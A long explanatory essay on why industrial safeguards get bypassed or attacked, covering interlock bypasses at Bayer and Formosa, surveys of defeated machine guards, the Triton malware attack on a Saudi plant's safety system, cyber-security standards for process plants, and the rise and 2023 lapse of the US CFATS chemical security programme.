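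The relief system opened, but its designers had allowed for no more than one or two per cent methomyl in the vessel, and the Board estimated that there was at least 40 per cent. The relief system shared no components with the interlocks, but it failed because bypassing them had exposed it to conditions far outside its design. Its probability of failure on demand had therefore depended on the interlocks being in use.

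Management had set no deadline for the restart, but stocks of methomyl were dwindling while demand for Larvin rose, and many staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week. A reorganisation had also reduced the technical help available to operators, and no technical adviser was on duty at night. Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* describes a premature restart under pressure to resume production. The Board could not determine whether fatigue had affected any particular decision.

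The company's hazard analysis team had missed all this in 2005. It assumed that the interlocks would be in use during every phase of operation. It noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system but made no recommendation about access. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had already asked for better procedures for bypassing interlocks during start-up.

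After the 2008 explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board told Bayer to examine the risk of intentional bypassing in every accident scenario it analysed. Bayer had revised the analyses for all its American plants by 2017, according to the Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017).

### How common is it?

Accident investigations cannot show how often staff defeat safeguards without an accident. Accident statistics in Germany could not show this for machine guards either, because they had no code for defeated guards. The country's workplace accident insurers tried to find out. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, asked about a thousand safety experts for their estimates and examined some 200 machines in detail. The main result, according to *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, a newer survey from the insurers' federation,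 DGUV, was that people had defeated more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines. This figure is informed opinion rather than a count, because the questionnaire asked the experts what percentage of devices they believed people had defeated, permanently or temporarily.

The newer survey was answered online between 2020 and 2022 by 839 people from many industries, most of them safety specialists. On average, they estimated that people defeat guards on 27.2 per cent of machines, with 17.2 per cent defeated for particular tasks and 10 per cent permanently. In the chemical industry, the total was 22.4 per cent. The drop from the earlier figure may not be an improvement, because the first study counted protective devices in one industry and the second counted machines in many. Still, 57 per cent of respondents thought the practice had declined over the previous decade.

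Respondents most often said that people defeat guards to find and clear faults (63 per cent), set up machines (52 per cent) or make repairs (51 per cent). These jobs often require someone to closely watch a moving part that the guard is meant to keep them away from. Movable guards such as interlocked doors were defeated most, with 45 per cent of respondents saying that this happens often or constantly. The figure was 15 per cent for light curtains and similar devices, which interrupt the work less.

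About half of the respondents reported at least one case in which a supervisor had known of a defeated guard, and only 17 per cent could rule it out.

| | Firms where a supervisor had tolerated a defeated guard | Firms where none had |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated guards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated guards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Firms that had an accident because of a defeated guard | 36.8% | 17.9% |

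DGUV takes this as evidence that managers strongly influence safety. That is plausible, but one person supplied all the answers about each firm, and someone who looks hard for defeated guards will also find more tolerant supervisors and more accidents. Company size may also explain some of the difference, because small firms had more defeated guards and tolerated them more.

### Permits, locks and incentives

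Plants can't forbid bypasses, because staff need them to test and repair equipment. They usually require a permit instead. Under CCPS guidance, a plant should have a formal policy, monitor the process while the interlock is off, set a time limit, and keep a record that everyone affected can see. After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's three other American PVC plants began to require a manager's signature, alternative safeguards, and a new evaluation every 24 hours.

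Time limits matter because a safety system in bypass has a PFD of 1. Bridges and colleagues complain that the reliability calculations in the standards for such systems cover the instruments but omit the chance that someone forgets to switch a system back on. If a system with a PFD of 0.01 spends one day a year in bypass, and demands are equally likely on any day, its average PFD rises only to about 0.013. If someone forgets to end the bypass for 30 days, it rises to about 0.09.

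A time limit on a bypass gives much less protection when people bypass the system just when they need it, as at Bayer. Suppose start-ups occupy 1 per cent of the year but produce half the dangerous demands. A system that operators bypass only during start-up is then available 99 per cent of the time but still misses about half the demands. A permit to bypass such a system has to name another safeguard that can do the same job during start-up.

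Locks and passwords make a bypass harder, and logs make it visible, but these measures can fail. Bayer had passwords, and Formosa's plant in Delaware City had two locks on each reactor's bottom valve, with one key held by the cleaning operator and the other by the control room operator. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key, and the cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and emptied it. Company policy required the handover to take place in the control room so that the controls were always watched. Because one person then had both keys, the second lock did not protect against choosing the wrong reactor.

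Machine builders face a similar problem with door switches, which workers can often fool with a spare actuator or a magnet. A coded interlock responds only to an actuator with the right code, and the highest level of coding has more than a thousand variants. Designers who follow ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, can use such devices but should also consider why anyone would want to defeat the guard. They list the tasks for each operating mode and check whether people can do them with the guard working, and whether defeating the guard would make the tasks quicker or easier. If it would, the designer should first try to remove that advantage, for example by adding a slow-speed mode for setting up the machine. If an incentive remains, the designer can hide the switch, use fasteners that workers can't undo, choose a coded interlock, or program the controls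 to detect tampering.

*Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) supports this order, attributing most tampering to protective designs that do not suit the work. The same reasoning applies to the two chemical plants. A stronger heater at Bayer would have removed the operators' original reason for bypassing the temperature interlock. At Illiopolis, a radio would have given the operator a quick way to ask what was in D310. Formosa's other plants already had radios or an intercom on the lower floor.

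### Where the likeness to an attacker ends

Production pressure is a common cause of failure that acts through people. It can weaken an interlock, a sampling rule and a shift handover in the same week, even though they share no sensor or wiring and a plant diagram shows them as separate. Regulators partly recognise this. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives other demands on an operator's time as one reason for refusing to credit the operator as an independent layer. However, that rule covers a single busy person, not a whole site that is short of staff and stock.

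Staff also adapt to improvements. Rasmussen warns that if engineers widen the margin between normal work and danger, people will probably use up the extra room. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. This can work because operators don't want to cross the boundary. The operator at Illiopolis would surely have left the valve alone if he had known the reactor was full.

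An attacker would use the same knowledge to cause the explosion deliberately. The operator only needed to get past the one interlock in his way, but a saboteur has reason to look for a moment when the later layers are also down, and a better heater would not stop him. Coded switches and well-kept locks work against both kinds of people, because they make a safeguard harder to get past. A bypass log that every operator can read shows the crew which layers are missing, but a saboteur with access to it could use it to choose when to strike.

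## Has anyone attacked a plant's safety systems on purpose?

In 2017 intruders installed malicious software, which security researchers named Triton or Trisis, on the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The intruders targeted the system that shuts the plant down in an emergency, whereas the operators at Illiopolis and Institute had bypassed particular interlocks to get a job done.

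### The Triton attack

The plant's safety system used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the intruders reached these controllers through the plant's networks and used Triton against them in June and August 2017. Triton gave them complete remote control of the safety system. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that the intruders designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. The safety system monitored burners and sulphur recovery, and Dark Reading reports that a malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas.

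Bugs in Triton led several safety controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and investigators of the shutdown then found the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice counts two emergency shutdowns, so the first apparently didn't stop the attack. The controllers' fail-safe design helped, but the plant's protection also depended on bugs that the next intruder's malware may not have.

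After the August attack failed, the intruders got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded, the FBI reports. Between February and July 2018, according to the indictment, they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers.

In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute, TsNIIKhM, for its connection to the Triton malware, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. On 24 March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The charges accuse him of crimes including conspiring and attempting to damage an energy facility. CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware* reports that a week later the Treasury added him and the institute's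 two most senior officials to its sanctions list. The American charges don't name the plant, but Hart Energy notes that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier reports had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea.

### What an intruder does to the calculation

Engineers rate the functions of a safety instrumented system by safety integrity level (SIL), a band of average PFD. In the earlier example of the vessel that needs cooling, the system had a PFD of 0.01. That figure covers equipment faults, and *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) warns that a SIL rating doesn't make a system immune to attack. An intruder who controls the system can leave its PFD at 0.01 for months, then raise it to 1 at a chosen moment.

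Disabling a safety system doesn't cause an accident by itself, because the safety system doesn't run the process. In an alert about Triton, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on a warning from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. The greater danger, in ICS-CERT's view, was to combine such malware with other malware that disturbs the process. The figures for the vessel show how much difference this makes:

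| What the intruder controls | Cooling fails | Alarm and operator fail | Safety system fails | Relief valve fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 a year | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 accident in a million years |
| Safety system only | 0.1 a year | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 accident in 10,000 years |
| Control and safety systems | When the intruder chooses | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 accident in 100 attacks |

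The second row assumes that nobody notices the disabled safety system and that the intruder waits for the cooling to fail on its own. In the third row, the intruder stops the cooling, silences the alarm and leaves a normal reading on the operator's screen. Three of the four factors in the original calculation then provide no protection, leaving only the relief valve.

The last row is also in a different unit, accidents per attack rather than LOPA's accidents per year. To convert it to accidents per year, an analyst would need to know how many such attacks to expect each year, and Cusimano and Gale point out that no database of frequencies exists for cyber events.

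After Buncefield, depots had to fit separate overfill protection, which guards against a broken gauge or a failed power supply. It may do little against an intruder if it shares a network with the gauge, because the network is a common cause of failure for both. Unlike the shared pressure sensor in the earlier example, the network has no known failure probability for an analyst to add to the calculation.

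### What the standards require

Companies that follow IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, have had to consider attackers since its 2016 edition, published the year before Triton. They must assess the security risks to the safety system, including deliberate attacks on its hardware and software. The assessment must describe the threats, their possible consequences and likelihood, and the measures that reduce them. Companies must also design the system with "the necessary resilience" against these risks. LOPA's criteria already included access security.

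The new clauses leave much unspecified. The standard refers readers to three other documents, which total 479 pages, and Cusimano and Gale complain that these contain no concise guidance on how to comply. A critical review, *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, points out that companies must control access to sensitive systems but get no guidance on who should have it. A company might think it reasonable to include its security guards, even though guards who can watch each other on patrol can't necessarily see what the other is typing. The review also lists weaknesses that investigators found at nuclear power plants, such as operators charging their phones from USB ports in the control room, and argues that the clauses would eliminate none of them.

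More detailed requirements come from IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. A company divides its control equipment into zones and identifies the conduits, or connections, between them. It then gives each zone a security level from 1 to 4. Marszal, in *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, defines the levels by the kind of person they should keep out:

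- Level 1 covers eavesdropping and casual exposure.
- Level 2 covers someone with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation.
- Level 3 covers a highly motivated person with sophisticated means, moderate resources and skills specific to industrial control.
- Level 4 covers the same kind of person with extended resources.

A security level under IEC 62443 is a set of design requirements, so an analyst can't use it as a PFD in LOPA. The requirements fall into seven groups, including control over who logs in, limits on the flow of data, and timely response to events. A zone's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any group, according to *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019). Excellent login controls therefore don't make up for an unguarded connection, which makes sense against an opponent who looks for the weakest point.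 In LOPA, a very good layer can make up for a poor one because the analyst multiplies their PFDs.

After Triton, Schneider Electric advised its customers to put safety systems on isolated networks and keep the controllers in locked cabinets. The FBI later recommended gateways that let data out of the safety system but nothing in. Both also recommended an alarm, similar in purpose to a bypass log, that appears on operators' screens whenever a controller's key is in the position that allows reprogramming.

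### Looking for a layer that cannot be hacked

Plants already have long lists of possible accidents from process hazard analysis, in which a team works through the equipment and asks what could go wrong and what would stop it. Marszal and McGlone propose going through these lists again with an attacker in mind. For each scenario, the analyst assumes that an intruder has taken over the control and safety computers and asks whether the intruder could cause the initiating event. If so, the analyst asks the same question about every safeguard. If the intruder could defeat them all and the consequences are serious, the plant needs either a safeguard that cannot be hacked or a suitable security level. A technical report described in ISA's *Building a Resilient World* contains a similar test. (ISA is the International Society of Automation.)

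Their simplest example is a drum that separates liquid from high-pressure fuel gas. A computer holds the pressure steady by adjusting a valve on the gas outlet. If the valve closes, the pressure rises, and the drum could burst and cause a fire or explosion. An intruder could close the valve, so the initiating event is hackable. The first safeguard is an operator who responds to a pressure alarm, but the alarm runs on the same computer system, so the intruder could disable it. The other safeguard is a spring-loaded relief valve with no connection to any computer, so the intruder can't stop it from opening. The analyst therefore marks the scenario as not hackable.

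People sometimes call the reviews "spring studies" because so many of these safeguards rely on springs. The safeguards also include check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction, and mechanical devices that stop a machine when it spins too fast.

Marszal and McGlone say that a cyberattack cannot cause a scenario that has one such safeguard. That is slightly too strong, because relief valves also fail on their own. At the rates of valve failure and closed block valves that CCPS found in its plant studies, the drum would be unprotected in about 1 to 6 per cent of cases where an intruder closed the outlet valve. Repeated attempts would improve the intruder's chances less than they do against software, because a relief valve that opens once will probably open again, and each attempt may alert the staff.

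A relief valve also has to be large enough for the conditions that arise, and the relief system at Bayer was not. An intruder might deliberately create conditions that a relief system is too small to handle, and the review can miss them if they aren't in its starting list of scenarios. The review also doesn't cover physical attacks on the plant.

Marszal describes a reactor that no relief valve could protect. Chemicals in it react with hydrogen and give off heat, and a flow of cool hydrogen keeps the temperature down. If that flow stops, the reaction speeds up until the vessel and its pipes melt. An intruder could disable all three safeguards: two alarms that operators respond to and one automatic safety function. The example company's risk criteria require security level 2 if the accident might kill one person, and the plant can reasonably reach that level. The criteria require level 4 if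 the accident might release a toxic cloud and kill several people outside the site, but most plants could reach that level only through difficult and expensive changes.

Marszal's solution is an analogue copy of the safety function. A second temperature sensor sends its signal to a simple relay, which cuts the power to the shutoff valve's control circuit when the reactor gets too hot. The circuit has no program for an intruder to change. But it closes the same shutoff valve as the digital version, so if that valve sticks, both fail. An analyst using LOPA should therefore hesitate to count the copy as a separate layer against equipment faults, even though it could be the only layer that works against a remote intruder.

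Marszal and McGlone think that mechanical safeguards explain why cyberattacks have done so little physical damage to process plants. They may well be right, but the reason could also be that few intruders have tried to cause an explosion. Both work for Kenexis, a consultancy that advises plants on these risks.

### Attacks and warnings in 2026

In July 2026 US agencies warned that Iranian hackers were targeting Siemens and Schneider industrial equipment in the United States (Poireault, *Iranian Hackers Target Siemens and Schneider Industrial Systems*, 2026). On 30 November the security company Palo Alto Networks published Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), about CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In late 2023 the group was putting ideological messages on the screens of industrial controllers.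 It has since rewritten control and safety logic, weakened alarms and left operators unable to see or control their processes. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) attributes these findings to Unit 42, which cites the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The group targeted water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Some of the safety logic may have run on ordinary controllers, so these attacks may not have involved a separate safety instrumented system like the one in Saudi Arabia. But an intruder who can both change the process and weaken the alarms is already close to the case in the last row of the table.

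On 19 August 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA warned of AI-assisted attempts to exploit Siemens S7 controllers in energy, water, manufacturing and other industries (Jones, 2026, *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn*). The agencies say the attackers used AI to write their attack scripts (Tom's Hardware, *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure*). S7 controllers are general-purpose devices, so the warning isn't evidence that anyone has used AI to defeat a safety instrumented system.

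Such tools could still weaken the assumptions behind the security levels, although they wouldn't reduce the protection a relief valve gives. Level 2 protection is designed for attackers with generic skills and few resources. If an AI tool gives those attackers skills specific to industrial control, a level 2 plant may need protection closer to level 3, even with the same equipment and the same opponents.

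## How did chemical regulators treat deliberate attack after 2001?

An attacker can hurt people with a plant's chemicals without touching its computers, by breaking open a tank or stealing a few cylinders to use elsewhere. American law hardly dealt with such attacks before 11 September 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2003 that no federal rules specifically required chemical plants to address terrorism.

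The accident rules of the 1990s required plants to study what could go wrong, maintain their equipment and plan for emergencies. Some of this helps against a saboteur, because a dike holds back a spill whoever caused it. But the studies started from equipment faults and ordinary mistakes, so plants did not have to consider what a person could do on purpose. The studies also left out theft, because a plant that loses a cylinder to a thief keeps running normally and the harm comes later in another place.

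By January 2013 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had ranked about 3,500 high-risk sites. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), about 90 per cent were ranked because someone might steal the chemicals or divert them to a wrongful use, and the other 10 per cent because of possible releases or sabotage.

### Assessing a plant from the attacker's side

In a security vulnerability assessment, a team works out who might attack a site, how, and whether they would succeed. CCPS published guidelines for these assessments in 2003. The oil industry developed its own method that year and began converting it into a national standard, API 780, as Moore describes in *API Standard 780 Security Risk Assessment Methodology*. The current edition is the American Petroleum Institute's *Security Risk Assessment Methodology for the Petroleum and Petrochemical Industries* (2026).

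The steps resemble those of a process hazard study, but the team looks for different things:

| Step | In a process hazard study | In a security vulnerability assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Equipment, and the limits it has to stay within | Anything an attacker might want to destroy, steal or contaminate |
| Threats | Faults and errors that can start an accident | Possible attackers, with their aims, skills and inside help |
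| Scenarios | The path from a fault to an accident | An attacker, a target and a way of reaching it |
| Existing measures | How often each safeguard fails when it has to act | Whether this attacker could avoid, disable or overpower each safeguard |
| Consequences | Harm from an accident at the plant | Harm at the plant or wherever the attacker takes the chemical |
| Recommendations | Better or additional layers of protection | Ways to deter, detect, delay or stop the attacker, or to make the target less harmful |

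Suppose a distributor keeps cylinders of toxic gas in a fenced yard. In a hazard study, the team might consider a forklift truck puncturing a cylinder and conclude that a single leak would injure few people outside the fence. Gas detectors and an evacuation plan would reduce the risk further. The security team considers someone posing as a customer to order the same cylinders. The detectors don't help against this because nothing leaks. Protection depends on staff checking who the buyer is and noticing when stock goes missing, and the hazard study may not have covered either.

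The operator who answers an alarm is a layer of protection in a hazard study, but the security team has to treat the same operator as a possible attacker who knows where the alarms are.

The oil industry's earlier manual, the American Petroleum Institute's *Security Vulnerability Assessment Methodology for the Petroleum and Petrochemical Industries* (2004), describes the assessment as evaluating how likely a threat is to succeed. That likelihood depends on the attacker and the target. A fence that keeps out trespassers may hardly slow an employee with a key, so the team can't assign the fence a single failure probability for every scenario, the way an analyst using LOPA would for a relief valve.

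### The American programme

In 2006 Congress ordered DHS to regulate the security of high-risk chemical sites. The department created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) the next year.

The US Department of Homeland Security listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each, based partly on how an attacker might use it. A site with 10,000 pounds of butane had to report to the department because butane can burn if someone releases it. For oxygen difluoride, which someone might steal to use as a weapon, the threshold was only 15 pounds, an amount that accident regulators have little reason to worry about.

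A site whose chemical holdings exceeded a threshold reported its location, chemicals and quantities in an online survey called the Top-Screen. If DHS thought the site might be high-risk, the owner had to submit a security vulnerability assessment. The department then either released the site from the programme or assigned it to one of four tiers. In January 2013 there were 117 sites in tier 1, the highest, 406 in tier 2, 1,040 in tier 3 and 1,932 in tier 4. Ten years later the department estimated that about 45,000 American sites made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, and it had designated some 3,200 of them, or 7 per cent, as high-risk. These figures come from GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026.

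The law exempted public water systems, wastewater plants, many port facilities and some other sites, whatever they stored.

The owner of a high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, in areas such as perimeter security, access control and cybersecurity. The standards specified results, and the owner chose how to achieve them. Officials explained that the owner of a large campus, for instance, might do better to put barriers around the chemicals than to fence the whole perimeter. Inspectors visited before the department approved a plan and came back regularly afterwards.

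Regulators rarely used their formal powers. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) counts 3,553 compliance inspections between fiscal year 2014 and May 2018, only two of which led to an order for corrective action. At one of those two sites, inspectors found neither the chain-link fence nor the alarm on the gate of the chemical storage cage that the site's plan described. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) credited its cooperative approach for the small number of orders. That is believable, since CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency that ran the programme in its later years, reports in *2023 Chemical Security Summit* (2023) that 35 per cent of compliance inspections led to repairs on the spot or other required actions.

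One of the 18 standards was "personnel surety", which included checking staff and unescorted visitors for links to terrorism. Companies can't do this themselves because they have no access to the government's terrorist watchlist. From December 2015 they could send names to DHS, use another federal vetting programme, check a transport worker's credential electronically, or look at a federal badge. DHS warned that looking at a badge gave less protection, because a guard may not be able to tell that it has expired or is forged.

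DHS says it vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or $8 per person and roughly $300,000 per match. Whether that was good value depends on what the 13 people would have done. A match doesn't prove that someone planned an attack, and the vetting misses insiders who aren't on the list. But it may also have deterred some people who expected to be caught.

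### Ranking sites by their casualties

DHS defined security risk as a combination of the consequences of an attack, the site's vulnerability and the threat from an adversary. But GAO found in 2013 that the department's risk tiers rested mainly on estimated human casualties. The department left out economic damage. It also ignored threat for the 90 per cent of sites that were ranked because of the risk of theft or diversion, and used five-year-old threat data for the rest. It treated every site as equally vulnerable, whatever its location or security.

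An invented example shows how this can affect a ranking. Suppose a successful attack would kill 1,000 people at one site and 300 at another, and that attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time at the first site and half the time at the second. A ranking by consequences puts the first site higher, but an attempted attack there would kill 50 people on average, compared with 150 at the second.

Officials left vulnerability out because site owners supplied the data, and officials had seen them both exaggerate and understate their weaknesses. The department preferred to consider vulnerability later, when it reviewed the security plan and inspected the site. Another argument for leaving it out, which GAO did not discuss, is that if better security moved a site to a lower tier, an owner could put up a fence, leave the programme and then neglect the fence without an inspector noticing.

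It therefore seems sensible to use consequences to decide which sites to regulate, and vulnerability to decide what they have to do. This doesn't settle which plans officials should read first, which mattered a great deal in 2013, when GAO estimated that the department would take seven to nine years to work through about 3,120 plans.

The reasons for ignoring threat were weaker. Officials said they could not predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical, and the analysis might cost more than it was worth. GAO pointed out that the sabotage model included threat even though it also assumed an attack at an unknown place. Nobody had recorded why the department treated the two differently.

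The consequence estimates also had faults. In 2011 officials corrected data on chemical releases and lowered the tier of about 250 sites, about 100 of which then left the programme. The next year they found that the model had left out population density for about 150 sites in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico, though this error did almost no harm. In 2015 GAO estimated that more than 2,700 sites had misreported how far a toxic cloud from their chemicals could spread.

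DHS accepted GAO's recommendations. It commissioned outside experts, who made 44 recommendations, and by May 2018 it had considered or acted on 39 of them. From late 2016, DHS introduced a new method that changed how officials scored all three elements of risk. Officials also began checking the surveys by hand and calculating the spread of toxic clouds themselves.

By February 2018 they had applied the new method to 29,195 sites and classed 3,500 as high-risk. Of these, 889 were already known to the department but had never been placed in a tier, 1,345 moved to a different tier, 265 were new to the programme, and only about 1,000 kept their previous tier. A further 430 sites lost their high-risk status. Some of the movement came from changes in what the sites stored, but much of it came from the new method. Owners had for years based their spending decisions on the old ranking.

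### The lapse of 2023

The programme always depended on temporary authority from Congress. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a motion to consider the bill was blocked in the Senate on 26 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The authority expired on 28 July.

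The rules are still in the Code of Federal Regulations but have no force, as SAFTENG's *UPDATE on CFATS* notes. In a letter of 24 August 2026, DHS confirmed that it could no longer require sites to report their chemicals, accept inspections or carry out their security plans. GAO's report of 8 September 2026 described the programme as discontinued. Owners now decide for themselves what security they need. CISA offers voluntary help through its ChemLock programme, but has cut most of the on-site assessments. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025.

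CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* estimates that the programme's lapse stopped 160 inspections and the vetting of 9,000 names a month. Four months after the lapse, Murray (2023) estimated in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that companies had decided whether to give access to about 36,000 unvetted people, that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals, and that hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed. Murray was then CISA's head of chemical security, and the agency was campaigning for Congress to restore the programme.

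Murray also wrote that the agency would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist in those four months. At the programme's overall rate of 13 matches in 500,000 people, 36,000 names would produce 0.9 matches on average. That makes the chance of at least one match about 60 per cent, which is just enough to justify "probably".

Companies wanted the programme back too. Quartz quotes Matt Fridley, head of security and safety at the chemical distributor Brenntag, who said that his company would continue with its security plans. He worried that companies under financial pressure might not, which is the drift that Rasmussen described.

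Industry representatives and CISA officials told GAO that the loss of vetting was the biggest problem. GAO recommended that CISA develop voluntary options for vetting. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns, and asked GAO to consider the matter closed, but GAO stood by its recommendation.

### Secrecy and safer chemicals

Firefighters and people who live near a plant need to know what it stores, and a 1986 law made plants report hazardous chemicals to local emergency planners and the public. An attacker could use the same information to choose a target. Congress had recognised this risk by 1999, when it restricted access to the worst-case accident scenarios that plants file with the government, to keep them off the internet.

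Under CFATS the balance moved further towards secrecy. In 2018 GAO found that the 1986 law might not cover more than 200 of the programme's chemicals. DHS had built a secure website to give responders the missing information, but few local officials used it. GAO interviewed 15 local emergency planning committees, whose areas contained 373 high-risk sites, and 13 said they had no access to the programme's data on the website. Firefighters who don't know what is burning are in danger whether an attack or an accident caused the fire. In 2013 an explosion of ammonium nitrate at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders.

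DHS also told plant owners little about how it ranked their sites, because it classified parts of the method as secret and restricted access to other parts. Nine of the 11 trade associations that answered GAO's questions in 2013 said that the department's explanations had not helped their members understand the tiers. Three said that this could make it harder for owners to decide how to reduce their risk. Knowing the formula could help owners see which changes would lower the danger, though it might also show attackers which sites the government feared most. Because of the secrecy, few outsiders could have spotted the mistakes in the model.

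Regulators could avoid some of these dilemmas if plants kept less of a dangerous chemical or replaced it with a safer one, an approach engineers call inherent safety. A plant that does this has less for anyone to steal or release, and less to hide. Environmental groups and trade unions wanted the government to be able to require such changes. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let it do so at some of the highest-risk sites, but the bill did not become law.

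Industry groups objected that security officials would be overruling the engineers who knew the process, and that a substitution can move a risk instead of removing it. A plant that halves its stock of a chemical may need twice as many deliveries, which puts more lorries carrying it through towns. Supporters could answer that some substitutions have no such drawback, and that an owner who pays for the change has little reason to consider the benefit to the neighbours. Both arguments seem right for some plants, which is a reason to make owners study the alternatives even where the government doesn't choose for them.

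CFATS encouraged owners to reduce their chemical stocks without requiring it. The department could not mandate particular security measures, but a site that reduced its stock enough could move to a lower tier or leave the programme. An owner could get the same benefit by moving the stock to another site.

### Did the programme reduce the risk?

CISA's main evidence is that sites increased their security measures by 58 per cent between their first plans and the plans it approved. Elsewhere the agency calls this an improvement of nearly 60 per cent in "security posture", but the figure only counts measures. Additional cameras at the front gate would raise the count without hindering a thief who comes in with a delivery.

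Inspections provide better evidence, because they found specific weaknesses that owners then had to fix. Officials told GAO that these included unmonitored intrusion detection systems and missing background checks. Fixing these weaknesses very likely made some sites harder to attack, but how much harder is unknown. GAO criticised the department in 2018 for not measuring the reduction in vulnerability, and CISA officials said in 2026 that they had not assessed the effects of ending the programme.

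A lack of attacks would be weak evidence about whether the programme worked. Suppose that without the programme, terrorists would successfully attack a high-risk site once every 50 years on average, at a steady rate. The chance of 16 years without a successful attack, about as long as the programme lasted, would then be 73 per cent. If the programme halved the rate, the chance would be 85 per cent. Sixteen years without an attack are therefore only slightly more likely with a programme that works well than with one that does nothing. For the same reason, three years without an attack since the programme lapsed would hardly suggest that it was useless.

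Even this calculation is generous to the programme, because attackers can go elsewhere. If a terrorist gave up on a regulated site and obtained the chemical from an exempt one, the programme's record would improve, but the public would be no safer. To detect this, someone would have to compare thefts and attempted attacks at regulated and exempt sites over many years. For its 2026 report, GAO tried to examine the programme's old inspection and enforcement data, but CISA no longer kept them in a form the auditors could use.

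## Can a probability be put on an attack?

When DHS ranked chemical sites, it mostly ignored the chance that anyone would attack them. In other work on terrorism, the department and its advisers have used a formula that includes it:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm from a successful attack. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone attacks a dam this year, half of such attacks succeed, and a successful attack would kill 200 people, the risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = 1 death a year.

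The formula closely resembles LOPA, with threat replacing the initiating event's frequency, and vulnerability replacing the layers' failure probabilities. Risk analysts disagree about whether the threat figure means anything when a person decides whether, where and how to attack.

### The case for a number

Ezell and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defend the formula while acknowledging its limits. They call the expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argue that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows. A seismologist can estimate the chance of an earthquake without knowing the state of every fault. In their view, an intelligence analyst does fundamentally the same thing when estimating the chance of an attack.

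Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar position by comparing attacks with software failures. Probability applies to software failures because a program's users don't know when an input that makes it fail will next arrive. Engineers used to say that it did not apply because these failures were "systematic": a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time. Littlewood and Strigini argue that "deliberate", like "systematic", describes how a failure comes about and not the series of failures that the system's owner sees. Even an attacker, who knows what he intends, doesn't know everything about the system. The owner may know it better but can't tell when the next successful attack will come. A probability here expresses strength of belief, since nobody can repeat the event many times and count the outcomes.

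They admit that some of these beliefs have much better support than others. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, and forecasters often predict mass behaviour well. They consider statistical extrapolation close to impossible for a single attack by a hostile government.

This is a good argument that a defender can put a probability on an attack, but it doesn't follow that the probability will stay the same once the defender acts on it. A burglar who finds one route into a building closed may well try another, whereas fixing one bug in a program doesn't make users send it the inputs that trigger the others.

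### The bioterrorism review

The dispute grew out of a 2006 DHS assessment that ranked 28 disease agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for an event tree with 18 stages, including whether a group would start an attack and which agent and target it would choose. Other models estimated the deaths. DHS meant the ranking to guide its spending on biodefence.

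A committee of scientists reviewed the method at the department's request. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticises mathematical mistakes and needlessly complicated models. The committee's more basic objection was that the experts had fixed the probability of each terrorist decision in advance, as if it were a random event. In the committee's view, that probability "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment before correcting it.

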